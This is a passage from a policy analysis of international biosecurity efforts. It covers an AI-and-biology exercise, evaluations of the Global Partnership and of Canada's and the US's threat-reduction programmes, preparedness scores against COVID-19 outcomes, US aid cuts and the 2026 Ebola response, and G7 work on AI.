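| Incentives, such as safety conditions on research grants | Useful, especially within a single country |
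| Screening built into the tools | Valuable in principle, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but unlikely to stop a determined attacker |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided, with doubts that countries could agree on enforcement |
| Limits on the data used to train models | Least support, because so much of the data is already public |

Participants agreed that existing security arrangements could not cope with AI-enabled threats, and nobody wanted to wait and see. But they showed little interest in a new treaty or regime. They preferred to improve existing arrangements and wanted an official international forum where countries could discuss the risks and agree on danger signs that should trigger action.

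The exercise is better evidence of what these experts believe than of how likely such an attack is. The organisers chose the assumptions behind the 60 million deaths, including that one infection in ten would cause severe paralysis and that no vaccine would arrive for 400 days. Participants found the scenario plausible, but some pointed out that attackers would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. The group was also narrow. Two of the 14 participants came from Twist Bioscience, and only one, the head of the German armed forces' Institute of Microbiology, had an obvious government post. A group with more serving officials might have been less enthusiastic about letting developers take the lead on safety rules.

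The report notes that participants may not share its recommendations. One is that countries should work together through a global platform, such as NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum. Participants had asked for an official forum, but governments did not create NTI's and have made no commitment to act on its advice.

### Whose priorities?

NTI's use of its own exercise to promote its own forum is part of a wider problem, which is that the same few people and funders reappear across this work. Sentinel Bio paid for NTI's framework on managed access, works with CEPI on a system that uses the same idea, and has a staff member who sits on the Forum and signed the statement. Sarah Carter co-wrote the framework, is a consultant to CEPI and also signed the statement. None of this is hidden or improper, but a health minister who hears NTI, CEPI and the Forum all recommend managed access might count three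 independent opinions when they are closer to one. Few people in the field have a financial reason to say so if that opinion is wrong.

Supporters can answer that very few people understand both AI and dangerous pathogens, so any serious project will draw on the same people. These organisations also publish findings that make the risk look less alarming. NTI's spring survey reported that Hong and colleagues had found no significant benefit from AI for beginners in the laboratory, and it described most recent progress in design tools as incremental. Publishing such findings is good evidence that the organisations are honest, but weaker evidence that they have chosen the right problems, since a funder worried mainly about engineered pandemics is unlikely to commission a study of whether its money would save more lives in ordinary disease control.

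Another objection is that nobody elected these groups. Voters cannot remove a foundation's director, and parliaments have no regular chance to question one. The usual reply is that the groups can only make suggestions, which governments and companies are free to reject. That reply is persuasive for the proposed ISO standard, because national standards institutes will argue over the text before anyone adopts it, but is weaker for the new group on testing AI models, whose membership is secret. If the leading AI companies adopt the group's reporting form, the form could influence decisions about which models to release before any government has considered it, and the public will not know who wrote it. NTI could name the participating organisations and still keep individual remarks confidential, although some Chinese or American testers might then stay away.

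The most practical worry is dependence on one donor. Severance and colleagues say the Munich exercise "would not have been possible" without Open Philanthropy. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, projects like this could end without any public debate. Governments are unreliable donors too. Congress delayed the expansion of US threat reduction for years, and each new chair of the Global Partnership brings new priorities. A foundation can at least plan without regard to elections and support ideas that no minister wants to defend.

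The best protection is probably a mixture of public and private money, as at CEPI, but small organisations find that harder to arrange. IBBIS's launch grant would pay ten people in Geneva for perhaps two years, and the grant is now nearly three years old. ISO standards typically take about three years to write, so if IBBIS wants to stay involved until the new one is finished, it will need funding for its staff until about 2029.

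## Do these efforts reduce biological risk?

The foundations and governments that fund this work presumably want to make a biological attack or a serious accident less likely. Almost nobody measures that likelihood directly. Funders instead count what is easier to see and argue from it that the risk must have fallen.

When a donor pays for a course on storing dangerous samples, the number of people who finish it is an output. If the country's laboratories then adopt better rules and equipment, and assessors give them a higher score, the country's capacity has improved. Performance is what people do in a real emergency or a realistic exercise, such as finding an outbreak a week sooner. Risk here is the chance that somebody deliberately misuses a pathogen. An improvement in one of these four measures often doesn't lead to an improvement in the next. A trained technician may leave for a better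 job, and staff at a laboratory with an excellent score may still forget to lock a freezer. Faster detection limits the damage from an attack, but prevents one only if it deters attackers.

The most familiar figures on the Global Partnership, such as the 344 projects in 158 countries that Davenport reported for 2025, count activity and don't measure whether the projects worked. The early results in Russia were better evidence because some of that work removed a danger directly. According to the Global Partnership, members helped destroy 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in 5.6 million munitions. Biological projects rarely produce such conclusive results, since a scientist can regrow a destroyed culture from a tiny sample.

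### The Chatham House evaluation

The Partnership operated for more than twenty years before anyone outside it evaluated the whole initiative. It engaged Chatham House for this in 2025, and the institute finished in February 2026. Two members paid for the evaluation, through Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program and Britain's International Biological Security Programme, according to Chatham House. Both programmes also fund many of the Partnership's biological projects, so they had an interest in the result, though organisations often pay for their own evaluations and this one produced some unflattering findings.

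According to the Global Partnership's public summary, the evaluators concentrated on how members share information, set priorities, find partners, start and carry out projects, and report results. They also asked how the Partnership's purpose had changed since 2002 and what the Partnership added to other initiatives. They carried out what the summary calls a "high-level review" of 13 projects or groups of projects, which the Partnership considers representative, but did not analyse the results of its thousands of projects in depth. The summary does not name the 13 or explain how Chatham House chose them.

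Chatham House concluded that the Partnership had played "a decisive role in reducing the risks it was set up to address", which is a strong claim for a study of processes. The claim is easiest to believe about the early work in Russia. Members later took up training courses and disease surveillance in Africa, but the conclusion is much weaker evidence about these activities because their effect on the risk of an attack is harder to trace.

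The evaluators' account of the Partnership's strengths is more convincing, because a study of processes can show them. The evaluators cited its link with the G7, its informality, its ability to bring different kinds of organisation together, and its members' willingness to support practical projects for several years. They thought coordination helped members achieve more together than they would separately, and that no other international body was better placed for this work.

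The evaluators also found that the Partnership was achieving less than it could. Some members treated it as a high priority, while others did little and sometimes missed meetings. Work lost continuity when the presidency changed, and members no longer agreed on one compelling problem to address, as they had when they focused on Russia's weapons. Many outsiders see the group as a Western body. A few members supplied much of the money and leadership, and a few committed individuals kept the work going. The evaluators thought this reliance on a few threatened the Partnership's survival in its present form, but that losing it would leave a dangerous gap.

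Chatham House made 17 recommendations. The public summary groups them under policy, membership and participation, the Partnership's profile, and operations, but does not list them. Members promised to respond to each one and to prepare a collective reply, which they do not appear to have published yet. The reply should show whether the less active members intend to contribute more, which matters to the Partnership's future.

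### Canada's evaluation of its own programme

Canada has looked more closely at results. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025) covers six years in which the programme spent about C$550 million on reducing threats from all types of weapons. Biological security received the most, C$237 million for 114 projects, though one COVID-19 project accounted for C$90 million of that.

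The consulting firm Goss Gilroy carried out the evaluation with help from a disarmament specialist. For each of four areas of work, the evaluators read the files of up to ten projects. They held 84 interviews for these case studies and 19 more with officials and outside experts, and they visited Europe, Laos and Thailand. They also reviewed research and 12 datasets on threats and countries' capacities. But they spoke in only a few cases to the people the projects were meant to help. Most interviews were with people who ran, funded or worked on projects and had reason to speak well of them.

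The evaluators judged the programme against a chain of expected results. They found strong evidence that it had improved knowledge, skills and equipment. They also found that people were using what they had learned to prevent, detect and respond to threats, but this evidence was less solid because older projects had not been required to report such outcomes and many newer ones had not run long enough to show them. They concluded that progress towards the final result, a reduced threat to Canadians and others, was "difficult to assess and attribute" to the programme.

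They dealt with that difficulty through contribution analysis, in which evaluators write down each step by which a project is supposed to reduce a threat, then check whether the evidence supports it. In one of their examples, laboratory staff learn to use and maintain safety cabinets, and a donor pays for secure storage. Outbreaks are then easier to detect and contain, which leaves fewer live samples that someone could turn into a weapon. Each step is plausible. The method can reveal a step that clearly fails, but it can't show whether the threat fell, or by how much.

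COVID-19 provided better evidence because it tested some of the work in a real emergency. Canada had paid for training and supplies at three laboratories in Ghana that were meant to test animals for infectious diseases. When the pandemic overwhelmed the only laboratory in the country that was testing people for the virus, these three could help. In Southeast Asia, a Canadian-backed project had already connected the emergency centres of ten countries. Their staff knew one another and were used to meeting online, and they used the network to share information about the pandemic. Both cases support the argument that the same equipment and habits are useful against several kinds of disease. But the programme had most reason to mention these cases, and nobody knows how Ghana would have managed without the Canadian money.

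The evaluators also found weaknesses. Some trainees were too senior to use the training, or likely to change jobs. New projects tended to come from organisations that Canada already knew. Applicants said that the Partnership's matchmaking was good in theory, but that most of the money came from Canada, the United States and Britain, so some potential applicants saw little point in applying. Canada's staff also maintained the Partnership's website and managed the matchmaking, and several long-serving officials were due to retire within a few years. This fits Chatham House's concern about dependence on a few people.

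Repeating the exercise with better data would be hard unless Canada changes its records. Officials had recorded 65 per cent of spending against a region or several countries at once, so the evaluators could not compare how much each country received with how much it improved. They suggested recording the countries involved in each project, which would be more useful for measuring results than another round of interviews.

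### American help and the missing comparison

The United States has published scores for individual countries, which makes its claims easier to examine. *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), from the American health policy organisation KFF, credits US investments with improvements in 9 of 15 technical areas between 2018 and 2023, and with faster responses to outbreaks. Summaries usually cite the 9 of 15 figure with little explanation.

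The annual report on health security from the U.S. Government (2024) covers 25 countries that had received American support for at least two years. The questionnaire behind the countries' scores covered 12 of 15 areas. Their average score rose in nine of those areas, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two. However, the scores come from governments' annual assessments of themselves.

The average score for communicating with the public about risks rose the most, from 2.3 to 3.2 on the five-point scale. The average for biosafety and biosecurity, the area closest to deliberate misuse, rose from 1.9 to 2.4. Only three of the 25 countries had reached a 4 in that area by 2023, and 13 were still at 1 or 2. The average for laboratory systems fell from 3.4 to 3.2, though the report attributes many of the declines in that area to a major change in the questions.

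All of these figures measure capacity in the same countries five years apart, with no comparison group of similar countries that received no American help. That is a serious problem for 2018 to 2023, when COVID-19 pushed almost every government to buy tests, hire staff and set up emergency centres. The American contribution could have been close to zero if similar countries without support also gained half a point in biosafety, or twice as large as it looks if they lost half a point.

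Comparing the United States' partner countries with the rest of the world doesn't show whether American help made a difference. By 2023, five of the 25 partners (20 per cent) had reached the Global Health Security Agenda's target, a score of 4 in at least five areas. Worldwide, 58 countries had reached it, about 30 per cent of those bound by the International Health Regulations. But the United States chose many partners because their health systems were weak, so they started further from the target.

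A fairer test would compare countries that began with similar scores and incomes. Few poor countries now remain without donor help, since the Pandemic Fund alone had awarded grants to 75 countries by late 2024. But the United States went from 17 formal partners in 2014 to more than 50 ten years later, so researchers could compare early partners with later ones over the years before the later ones received support. They could also check governments' self-assessments against outside evaluations, which 17 partner countries completed in 2023.

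The claim about faster responses should in principle be stronger, because it concerns performance. But KFF gives no average response times from before or after, and the annual report mostly describes successful cases. In Senegal, for example, investigators confirmed within two days that bird flu had killed large numbers of birds in a national park, and officials began protective measures within 72 hours. On an archived page, the CDC, the American public health agency, credits its support with faster responses in Liberia and Uganda, based on before-and-after comparisons within each country. Liberia had just been through the worst Ebola epidemic on record, so its doctors and officials would probably have reacted faster to the next suspicious case even without American training.

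A better measure is the 7-1-7 target, under which a country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more, and complete the first steps of its response within another seven. Zambia has used it to review one anthrax and two cholera outbreaks. If donors asked every partner to publish how long these steps took in all outbreaks, including the badly handled ones, they would have a record of performance that depended much less on opinion.

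Money and training also cannot overcome every obstacle. By March 2020, US agencies had committed more than $1.2 billion to this work over five budget years, according to the trade news site HSToday. Officials still reported problems, often beyond American control, such as a shortage of people to carry out health policies.

### Did preparedness scores predict what happened in COVID-19?

COVID-19 was the first chance to compare preparedness scores with performance in nearly every country at once. Researchers used scores from Joint External Evaluations (JEEs) and NTI's Global Health Security Index, which came out in October 2019, weeks before the pandemic.

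Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries that scored higher on preparedness did not tend to report fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. The two scores correlated closely with each other (0.82, where 1 is perfect) but only weakly with deaths (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation). Both correlations with deaths were positive, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, though neither score accounted for more than about a seventh of the differences between countries.

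Other researchers found much the same. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that by 2022 most published tests had concluded that the index failed. Good laboratories can't plausibly have caused more deaths, so something else must have differed between countries with high and low scores. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Timing is one of them. The virus travelled with air passengers, so it probably reached many rich, well-connected countries before their doctors knew how to treat it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and Britain for longer. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between index scores and deaths per capita was 0.52, so higher-scoring countries again tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55,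 so higher-scoring countries now tended to have fewer. A study ending in the summer of 2020 would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one ending a year later. But Goldschmidt's sample was small, and differences in vaccination may have affected the July 2021 result.

How countries count deaths probably matters more. If two countries of equal size each lose 10,000 people, the one with enough tests and good records might report 9,000 of the deaths, and the other only 3,000. The better-prepared country would then appear to have done three times as badly. Better-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die from the virus.

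*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* tried to correct for both problems. The table shows how the result changed at each step, 300 days after a country's first reported case and adjusted for national income.

| Deaths used in the comparison | Difference in death rate for each 10 per cent rise in the index | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
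| Reported deaths | 3 per cent higher | 7 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 7 per cent lower | 17 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and for age | 10 per cent lower | About 20 per cent lower to no difference |

The link was stronger after 100 days, when a 10 per cent rise in the index was associated with a death rate about 16 per cent lower. It was stronger still for the detection section of the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). This makes sense if laboratories and surveillance help most at the start, before the virus has spread widely and political decisions about closures and vaccines matter more.

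These corrections are reasonable but uncertain. Researchers have to estimate how many deaths each country missed, and the estimates are least reliable where records are worst. The 300-day result is only just statistically significant. Researchers might also keep adjusting a disappointing result until it looks right, although age and missing deaths are obvious things to correct for whatever the first result was.

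Later studies have not settled the matter. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, which compared 96 countries, found that JEE scores were of limited use for predicting COVID-19 deaths, but that countries with higher scores had lower death rates from other infectious diseases. *The role of universal health coverage and global health security nexus* found no association in Africa between health security scores and COVID-19 infections or deaths, and its authors warned that countries' own reports might be biased.

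The difference may arise because the JEE suits ordinary outbreaks better than pandemics. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, examined the two separately because earlier research had linked higher scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases. A country can stop a cholera outbreak in one district with a good laboratory and a trained response team. In a pandemic it also needs hospital beds, public trust and a government willing to act, and visiting experts cannot easily score the last two.

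Wealth and general health care make even the favourable results hard to interpret. The African study cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.85 between JEE scores and a measure of access to essential health services. Countries with good clinics tend to have good scores and fewer deaths from infections, so it is difficult to tell how much the preparedness programmes contributed. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, still describe the differences between countries as "incompletely explained". They used excess mortality, the number of deaths above that expected from earlier years, which avoids relying on each country's count of COVID-19 deaths.

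The scores seem to give some information about a country's ability to find and count cases, and preparedness probably saved some lives early in the pandemic. But the scores were a poor guide to how any particular country would do. A donor can reasonably use them to choose what to fix, but not as proof that an investment has saved lives.

### Measuring attacks that don't happen

COVID-19 killed millions of people in almost every country, and researchers still disagree about whether better scores helped. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that the same kind of study is impossible. The Canadian evaluators looked at two databases, which showed fewer and less serious biological incidents between 2013 and 2023, but they said it was impossible to assess how much Canada's programme had contributed. The databases focus on terrorists and other non-state groups, so they are of little help with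 secret government programmes. Plots that the police stop early may also never become public.

A period without an attack is weak evidence that a programme works. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a serious attack is 2 per cent a year and a programme cuts it to 1 per cent, which would be an enormous success. The chance of getting through ten years without an attack would rise from 82 to 90 per cent, so an observer who saw ten such years would have almost no way to tell whether the programme had worked. Even a hundred years without an attack would be less than three times as likely with the programme as without it.

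The programme could still be worth the money. KFF puts the economic losses from the 2003 SARS outbreak at about $30 billion. If an attack did similar damage, cutting its yearly chance by one percentage point would be worth about $300 million a year, more than the roughly $228 million Congress allowed for biological threat reduction in 2024. But nobody has measured how much the programme reduces that chance. If the reduction were a hundredth as large, it would be worth only about $3 million a year, and the programme would not be worth its budget on this measure.

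Average scores are also a weaker guide to the risk of theft than to the risk of natural outbreaks, because a thief can look for the least secure freezer. Raising the average biosafety score of 25 countries from 2.4 to 3 might do little to prevent theft if only places that were already fairly secure improved. And if AI makes it easier to build a virus without stealing one, the total risk could rise even if every laboratory project succeeds, so comparing the risk before and after would make useful projects look like failures.

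Donors could measure risk more directly by tracking particular weaknesses. They could count the sites in a country that hold anthrax before and after a project, or send a team to test whether an outsider can get into the storeroom. American-installed security systems reportedly stopped an attempted theft in Indonesia in 2007. That is stronger evidence than a long list of workshops, though it is a single case and the account comes from the government that paid for the systems. Kenya could also repeat its 2026 bird flu exercise in two years, with outside observers and a similar scenario, and publish which of the original weaknesses remained.

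## What happens when a major donor cuts back?

The United States has long been the largest donor to this work, and since January 2025 it has cut or reorganised most of what it did. In the same period it left the WHO, which is based on a treaty. We can therefore roughly compare how well informal arrangements and treaties keep a donor committed.

### From the aid freeze to a new strategy

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid. A stop-work order then froze payments, even for work already under way. According to KFF, some projects lost the money for moving samples to laboratories and for contact tracers' phone bills. Many of the organisations running these projects laid off staff. On 4 February the State Department issued a waiver for "life-saving services" that covered some outbreak work, but organisations had trouble getting permission to restart and then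 getting paid.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's main aid agency, had about 50 people supporting the response to outbreaks abroad, and within weeks that number fell to six. The administration told Congress on 28 March that it intended to dissolve the agency, and the surviving programmes moved to the State Department in July.

Trump had also announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and he stopped US funding for it. The country formally left in January 2026. His administration refused to be bound by the latest revision of the International Health Regulations or by the WHO's new pandemic agreement, and it withdrew the Biden administration's 2024 health security strategy.

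In September 2025 the United States published the America First Global Health Strategy. It now negotiates a multi-year agreement with each country it helps, and most of those countries are supposed to be paying for their own programmes by the end. The strategy's health security goals are to detect dangerous outbreaks within seven days and start responding within 72 hours of detection. Both are sensible, and the first matches the first part of the 7-1-7 target that some countries already use.

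### What Congress approves and what agencies spend

In the 2024 fiscal year the United States provided $1.25 billion for health security work with individual countries. The administration has since asked for much less, but Congress approved $1.1 billion for 2026, 12 per cent below the 2024 figure. More has changed than these two figures show.

However, an appropriation only gives an agency permission to spend. The agency still has to commit the money to a grant or contract before that permission expires, and then pay the bills. In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *Global health update*, a George W. Bush Institute bulletin, that Republican Senator John Cornyn had obtained several promises from the White House about money Congress had already approved. These included completing a planned transfer of more than $270 million from the State Department to the CDC and committing funds for HIV programmes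 before they expired in September. Most of this was not biosecurity money, but it passes through the same department, and a senator from the president's own party evidently thought he needed a guarantee. KFF's August review gives no figure for how much of the $1.1 billion agencies have spent, and lists the status of the money among the things to watch.

In 2024 the United States gave $100 million to CEPI, an international vaccine funder, and $250 million to the Pandemic Fund. The Trump administration cancelled or suspended these contributions, although Congress called for similar amounts to continue. A bipartisan group of specialists convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had asked the government to keep supporting both funds (CSIS's *A New Era in Health Security*). Neither fund could do much about the decision, because American contributions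 were voluntary.

### The threat reduction budgets

Cuts to the Pentagon's threat reduction programme have been less abrupt than the end of USAID, but the programme's budget has fallen further on paper than the civilian one. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $282.2 million, about a fifth less than the roughly $351 million Congress had allowed for 2024. Both the House and the Senate agreed to the full request, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025) of the defence bill.

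The next cut may be as large. The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026), published under the Defense Department's new name, requests $221.3 million for 2027, down from $282.8 million enacted for 2026. The stated reason is to match the new defence strategy and have allies pay more of the cost. These totals include nuclear and chemical work, with no separate figure for biology. If biology kept its 2024 share of about two-thirds, its funding would fall from $228 million that year to roughly $184 million in 2026 and $144 million in 2027. The Pentagon could also protect biology by cutting the other work more. DTRA, the agency that runs the programme, still treats threat reduction as part of its plan for deterring biological attacks, alongside better methods of tracing who carried one out.

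It is harder to tell what has happened to the State Department's own biological threat reduction work, because it is such a small part of the department's budget that Congress could end or double it without visibly changing the total. A deal in Congress in January 2026 cut the department's overall funding, including foreign aid, by 16 per cent, according to *Proposed Cuts to Diplomacy and International Assistance Out of Step*, an analysis by USGLC, a coalition that lobbies for such spending. The administration requested a further cut of 26.8 per cent for 2027, by the Congressional Research Service's calculation (2026). The House bill would cut only 6 per cent (House Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2027*).

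### Other donors were cutting too

When Trump first tried to leave the WHO, in 2020, European governments put in extra money until President Biden reversed the decision. Many people hoped they would do so again in 2025. In the collection that Bollyky (2025) introduces in *Global Health Multilateralism Without the United States*, Emma Ross of Chatham House explains why they did not. In 2023 the United States spent far more on global health than the next four donors (Britain, Germany, Japan and France) combined, so its funding was much more than any of them could afford to replace. They were also under pressure to spend more on defence because of the war in Ukraine.

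Britain reduced its health aid by 39 per cent in 2025 and plans to cut its overall aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income in 2027. France, Germany and the Netherlands also announced cuts. Ross points out that the European cuts began before the American ones, so Washington is not to blame for all of them.

Aid from rich countries fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest fall on record. American aid fell by 57 per cent, or more than $35 billion, which accounts for most of the drop. These OECD figures appear in the World Health Summit's *"America First" Global Health Strategy* (2026), a commentary that strongly criticises the administration.

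Some governments and funders filled part of the gap. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, and Ghana removed a limit on the tax money that goes to its national health insurance, which raised funding by 60 per cent. By autumn 2025, Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, had raised more than $9 billion of its $11.9 billion target without American help. But laboratory security, unlike vaccines for children, is neither popular with donors nor easy to explain. Two of the Global Partnership's three main funders, the United States and Britain, have also made deep cuts in aid, though Britain's spending on biological security comes under a separate security strategy, which may protect it.

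### Agreements with one country at a time

By late July 2026 the United States had completed 34 of its new bilateral agreements, and 71 countries were working on plans to carry out American-funded programmes, according to Johnson. KFF reports that every agreement signed so far includes health security.

The administration's case is partly about American taxpayers. Its 2027 budget promises to root out fraud in foreign aid and make foreign partners "contribute their fair share". A better argument, which many people who dislike the cuts would accept, is that an agreement stating from the start how much the host country will pay, and when, at least makes both sides face the cost of running what donors build. Johnson thinks such partnerships can raise a country's own health spending, reduce overheads and build systems that last. Bollyky was struck by how little African leaders protested when USAID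 closed, which he attributes partly to their mixed feelings about how aid had worked.

Critics call the result a patchwork. The World Health Summit commentary argues that the agreements are not tied to where disease is worst or to measurable results. It also warns that the United States is making its own deals for access to dangerous pathogens while WHO members negotiate common rules on sharing samples and the benefits that come from them.

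The United States has already lost some partners over the handling of health data. Ghana rejected a proposed agreement worth $109 million because health and genetic data could have left the country without matching protections. Zimbabwe refused one over similar questions, including whether it would have access to any drugs or vaccines developed from the data. Kenya's agreement, worth $2.5 billion, went ahead only after a legal challenge over patients' privacy. A country that bargains alone with its largest donor has little room to improve the terms, although it can refuse them, as Ghana and Zimbabwe did.

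The agreements are also informal, and each has only two parties. They are memorandums of understanding, which usually create no legal obligation, and they depend on money that Congress approves one year at a time. A health minister who plans a five-year budget around one is relying on future American governments to honor it.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

The first serious test came quickly, with an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). In February 2026 the United States had signed an agreement with the DRC to reduce American funding over time and have the Congolese government take over more of the work. On 5 May the DRC told the WHO about a possible Ebola outbreak, and laboratory tests confirmed it ten days later. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. The outbreak also reached Uganda.

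KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), published in July, found that the American response was about as fast as in the two previous large outbreaks, though many people had expected it to be slow, and that initial funding was much larger. The table combines KFF's figures with the latest count for the DRC, from Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026).

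| | West Africa, 2014–16 | DRC, 2018–20 | DRC and Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from confirmed cases until the CDC activated its emergency centre | 110 days | About 10 months | 2 days |
| Early American money | $21 million in the first six months | $98 million in the first year | $375 million pledged within five weeks |
| American share of donors' money | 41 per cent | 34 per cent | 41 per cent of pledges |
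| Vaccine | None at first; trials from 2015 | Available; more than 236,000 people received it | None; trials from July 2026 |
| Cases and deaths | 28,610 and 11,323 | 3,470 and 2,287 | 12,254 and 6,025 in the DRC by 30 November |

KFF's finding is good evidence that the United States could still react after the cuts. The State Department announced its first $23 million four days after the laboratory confirmation. It also gave CEPI $50 million for work on a Bundibugyo vaccine, after the administration had halted the regular American contribution.

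But the comparison starts once somebody has reported the outbreak, and much of the work that lost funding in 2025 was meant to help countries find outbreaks sooner. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) describes "potentially severe delays in detection" and many cases by the time anyone confirmed the disease. The CSIS group had warned that the United States often hears about outbreaks first because local health workers trust the CDC staff they know. The cuts may have contributed to the delay, but no published comparison separates their effect from that of the armed conflict, displaced people, migrant miners and heavy cross-border traffic in the affected area, all of which make it harder to collect samples and trace patients.

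Promised money is also easier to count than delivered money. In mid-June, when the CDC released $107 million, donors together had delivered less than a tenth of their pledges (The Straits Times, *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response*, 2026). In July, Johnson reported, staff at treatment centres were striking over unpaid salaries, and four out of five new cases in eastern Congo came from unidentified chains of infection. The White House had asked Congress in June for more than $1.4 billion, including $500 million for global health security (Hunnicutt, *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress*, 2026). That $500 million is almost half a normal year's budget for global health security. Congress had not approved the request when KFF published its comparison.

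KFF also found that the two State Department bureaus in charge of the response had lost staff over the previous year, and that at first nobody at the White House was assigned to coordinate the agencies. The CDC had 23 field staff in the DRC and more than 100 people in Uganda. The United States had eventually deployed over 3,500 people, many of them soldiers, to West Africa, where there was no war. InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations with an interest in restoring their funding, argues that weaker American technical leadership has reduced the number of experts available in an emergency and made coordination worse (InterAction's *DRC Ebola Policy Paper July 2026* (2026)).

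Private money could not make up the difference. The Gates Foundation committed $15 million in May, including $5 million each for Africa CDC and the WHO's African office (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits $15 Million to Support Ebola Response in DR Congo*, 2026). The money was useful because it came early, but it was 4 per cent of the American pledge.

KFF's comparison covers only about the first two months. It includes about 3,200 cases up to 25 July, and by the end of November the total in the DRC was nearly four times as high. A quick start did not contain the outbreak, and violence was still slowing the response. Without a proven vaccine, a larger American effort might have failed too.

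### Would a treaty have held the United States?

The United States left the WHO despite the organisation's founding treaty. It had to wait a year to leave formally because it had agreed, when it joined in 1948, to give a year's notice. That notice period had earlier allowed Biden to cancel Trump's 2020 withdrawal in January 2021, before it took effect. In 2025, though, the money stopped at once. The United States had supplied about a fifth of the WHO's budget, and Bollyky puts the resulting shortfall at $600 million for that year. According to the World Health Summit, the organisation was cutting about a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

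Supporters of treaties can fairly answer that this one never covered most of WHO's funding. Members owe WHO fixed dues, but most of its income is voluntary, and a government can stop a voluntary payment without breaking any promise. A treaty that fixed each donor's spending on laboratories and surveillance would be a stronger commitment, but it would be very hard to get donors to sign, and nobody could force the United States to pay even if it did.

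Treaties may work better when they forbid something than when they require yearly payments. The United States remains in the BWC, so it is still barred from making biological weapons even though it cut its aid budget. But countries can also leave treaties, as the United States did with the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights in 2020.

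Leaving an informal body is less dramatic because it usually requires no formal exit. The United States remains a member of the Global Partnership and is due to lead it in 2027, whatever it decides to spend. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it still takes part in the GHSA. A later government could return easily because it would have no treaty to rejoin, but in the meantime the other members may not know what to plan for. A formal exit is clearer, but it can encourage other countries to follow. Argentina announced its own departure from the WHO within weeks of the US announcement, and Hungary, Israel and Russia said they would consider leaving.

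Some cooperation also continued after the United States left the WHO. During the Ebola outbreak, the United States did not formally coordinate with the WHO, but the DRC, the WHO and Africa CDC named the American CDC in their response plan as joint leader for disease surveillance and laboratories. Scientists could apparently keep working together without US membership in the WHO, though KFF warns that the lack of formal ties may hinder communication.

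American law did more than either kind of international arrangement to limit the cuts. Congress kept most of the health security budget, and the Pentagon's programme still has its own law and its own line in the defence budget. But Congress also approved the smaller Pentagon budget, and the administration can be slow to spend what it receives. A country such as the DRC would be safer with several donors of similar size, so that it could not lose 41 per cent of the money because of one election. But several of the governments that might have been among those donors were cutting their own aid in 2025.

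## What have the Global Partnership, the GHSA and the G7 done about AI?

Canada took over the Global Partnership in January 2025, the month the United States froze its foreign aid, and promised a strategy on problems common to all types of weapons, including new technology. Termorshuizen (2025) gave the reason in *Welcoming Remarks* to members in Ottawa on 12 February, saying that AI, advanced robotics, biotechnology and 3D printing could all "shorten the path" to weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Termorshuizen, who prepares G7 summits for Canada's prime minister, wanted the Partnership to find specific ways to reduce that danger and to use the same technologies against weapons programmes.

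### The workshop at Wilton Park

Canada funded the work quickly, signing a C$5.03 million agreement on 6 March with Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy discussions. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Emerging Disruptive Technologies and Global Non-proliferation Excellence (EDGE) Initiative* (2025), the agency had until the end of March 2026 to hold two workshops, one on technological trends and one on future scenarios, and to write a report with an action plan. The amount is slightly more than Canada committed to its laboratory project in Laos, which lasted about three years. It seems like a lot for two workshops and a report, but no breakdown is public and the grant may also have paid for research.

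Cindy Vestergaard of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote the background paper, *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025). She wrote that the most immediate worries in biology were that someone could recreate a known virus or make existing bacteria more dangerous. Several technical obstacles remained, such as assembling long pieces of DNA and getting an engineered organism to work. She thought that AI systems able to set and pursue their own goals "may be a decade away", though agents for particular tasks already existed. That estimate dated quickly, as within a year CEPI was designing its vaccine platform around AI agents.

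Weapons experts, technology companies and academics met at Wilton Park from 2 to 4 June. They agreed that governments had recognised the danger long ago but had done little about it. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) describes earlier efforts as "largely siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc", as one would expect from a group in which each member chooses its own projects. Canada, for example, had already paid for WHO reports on emerging technologies in 2021 and 2023, both of which appear in the Global Partnership's list of biosecurity news. NTI also runs a regular survey of AI and biology, so a shortage of surveys was probably not the main problem.

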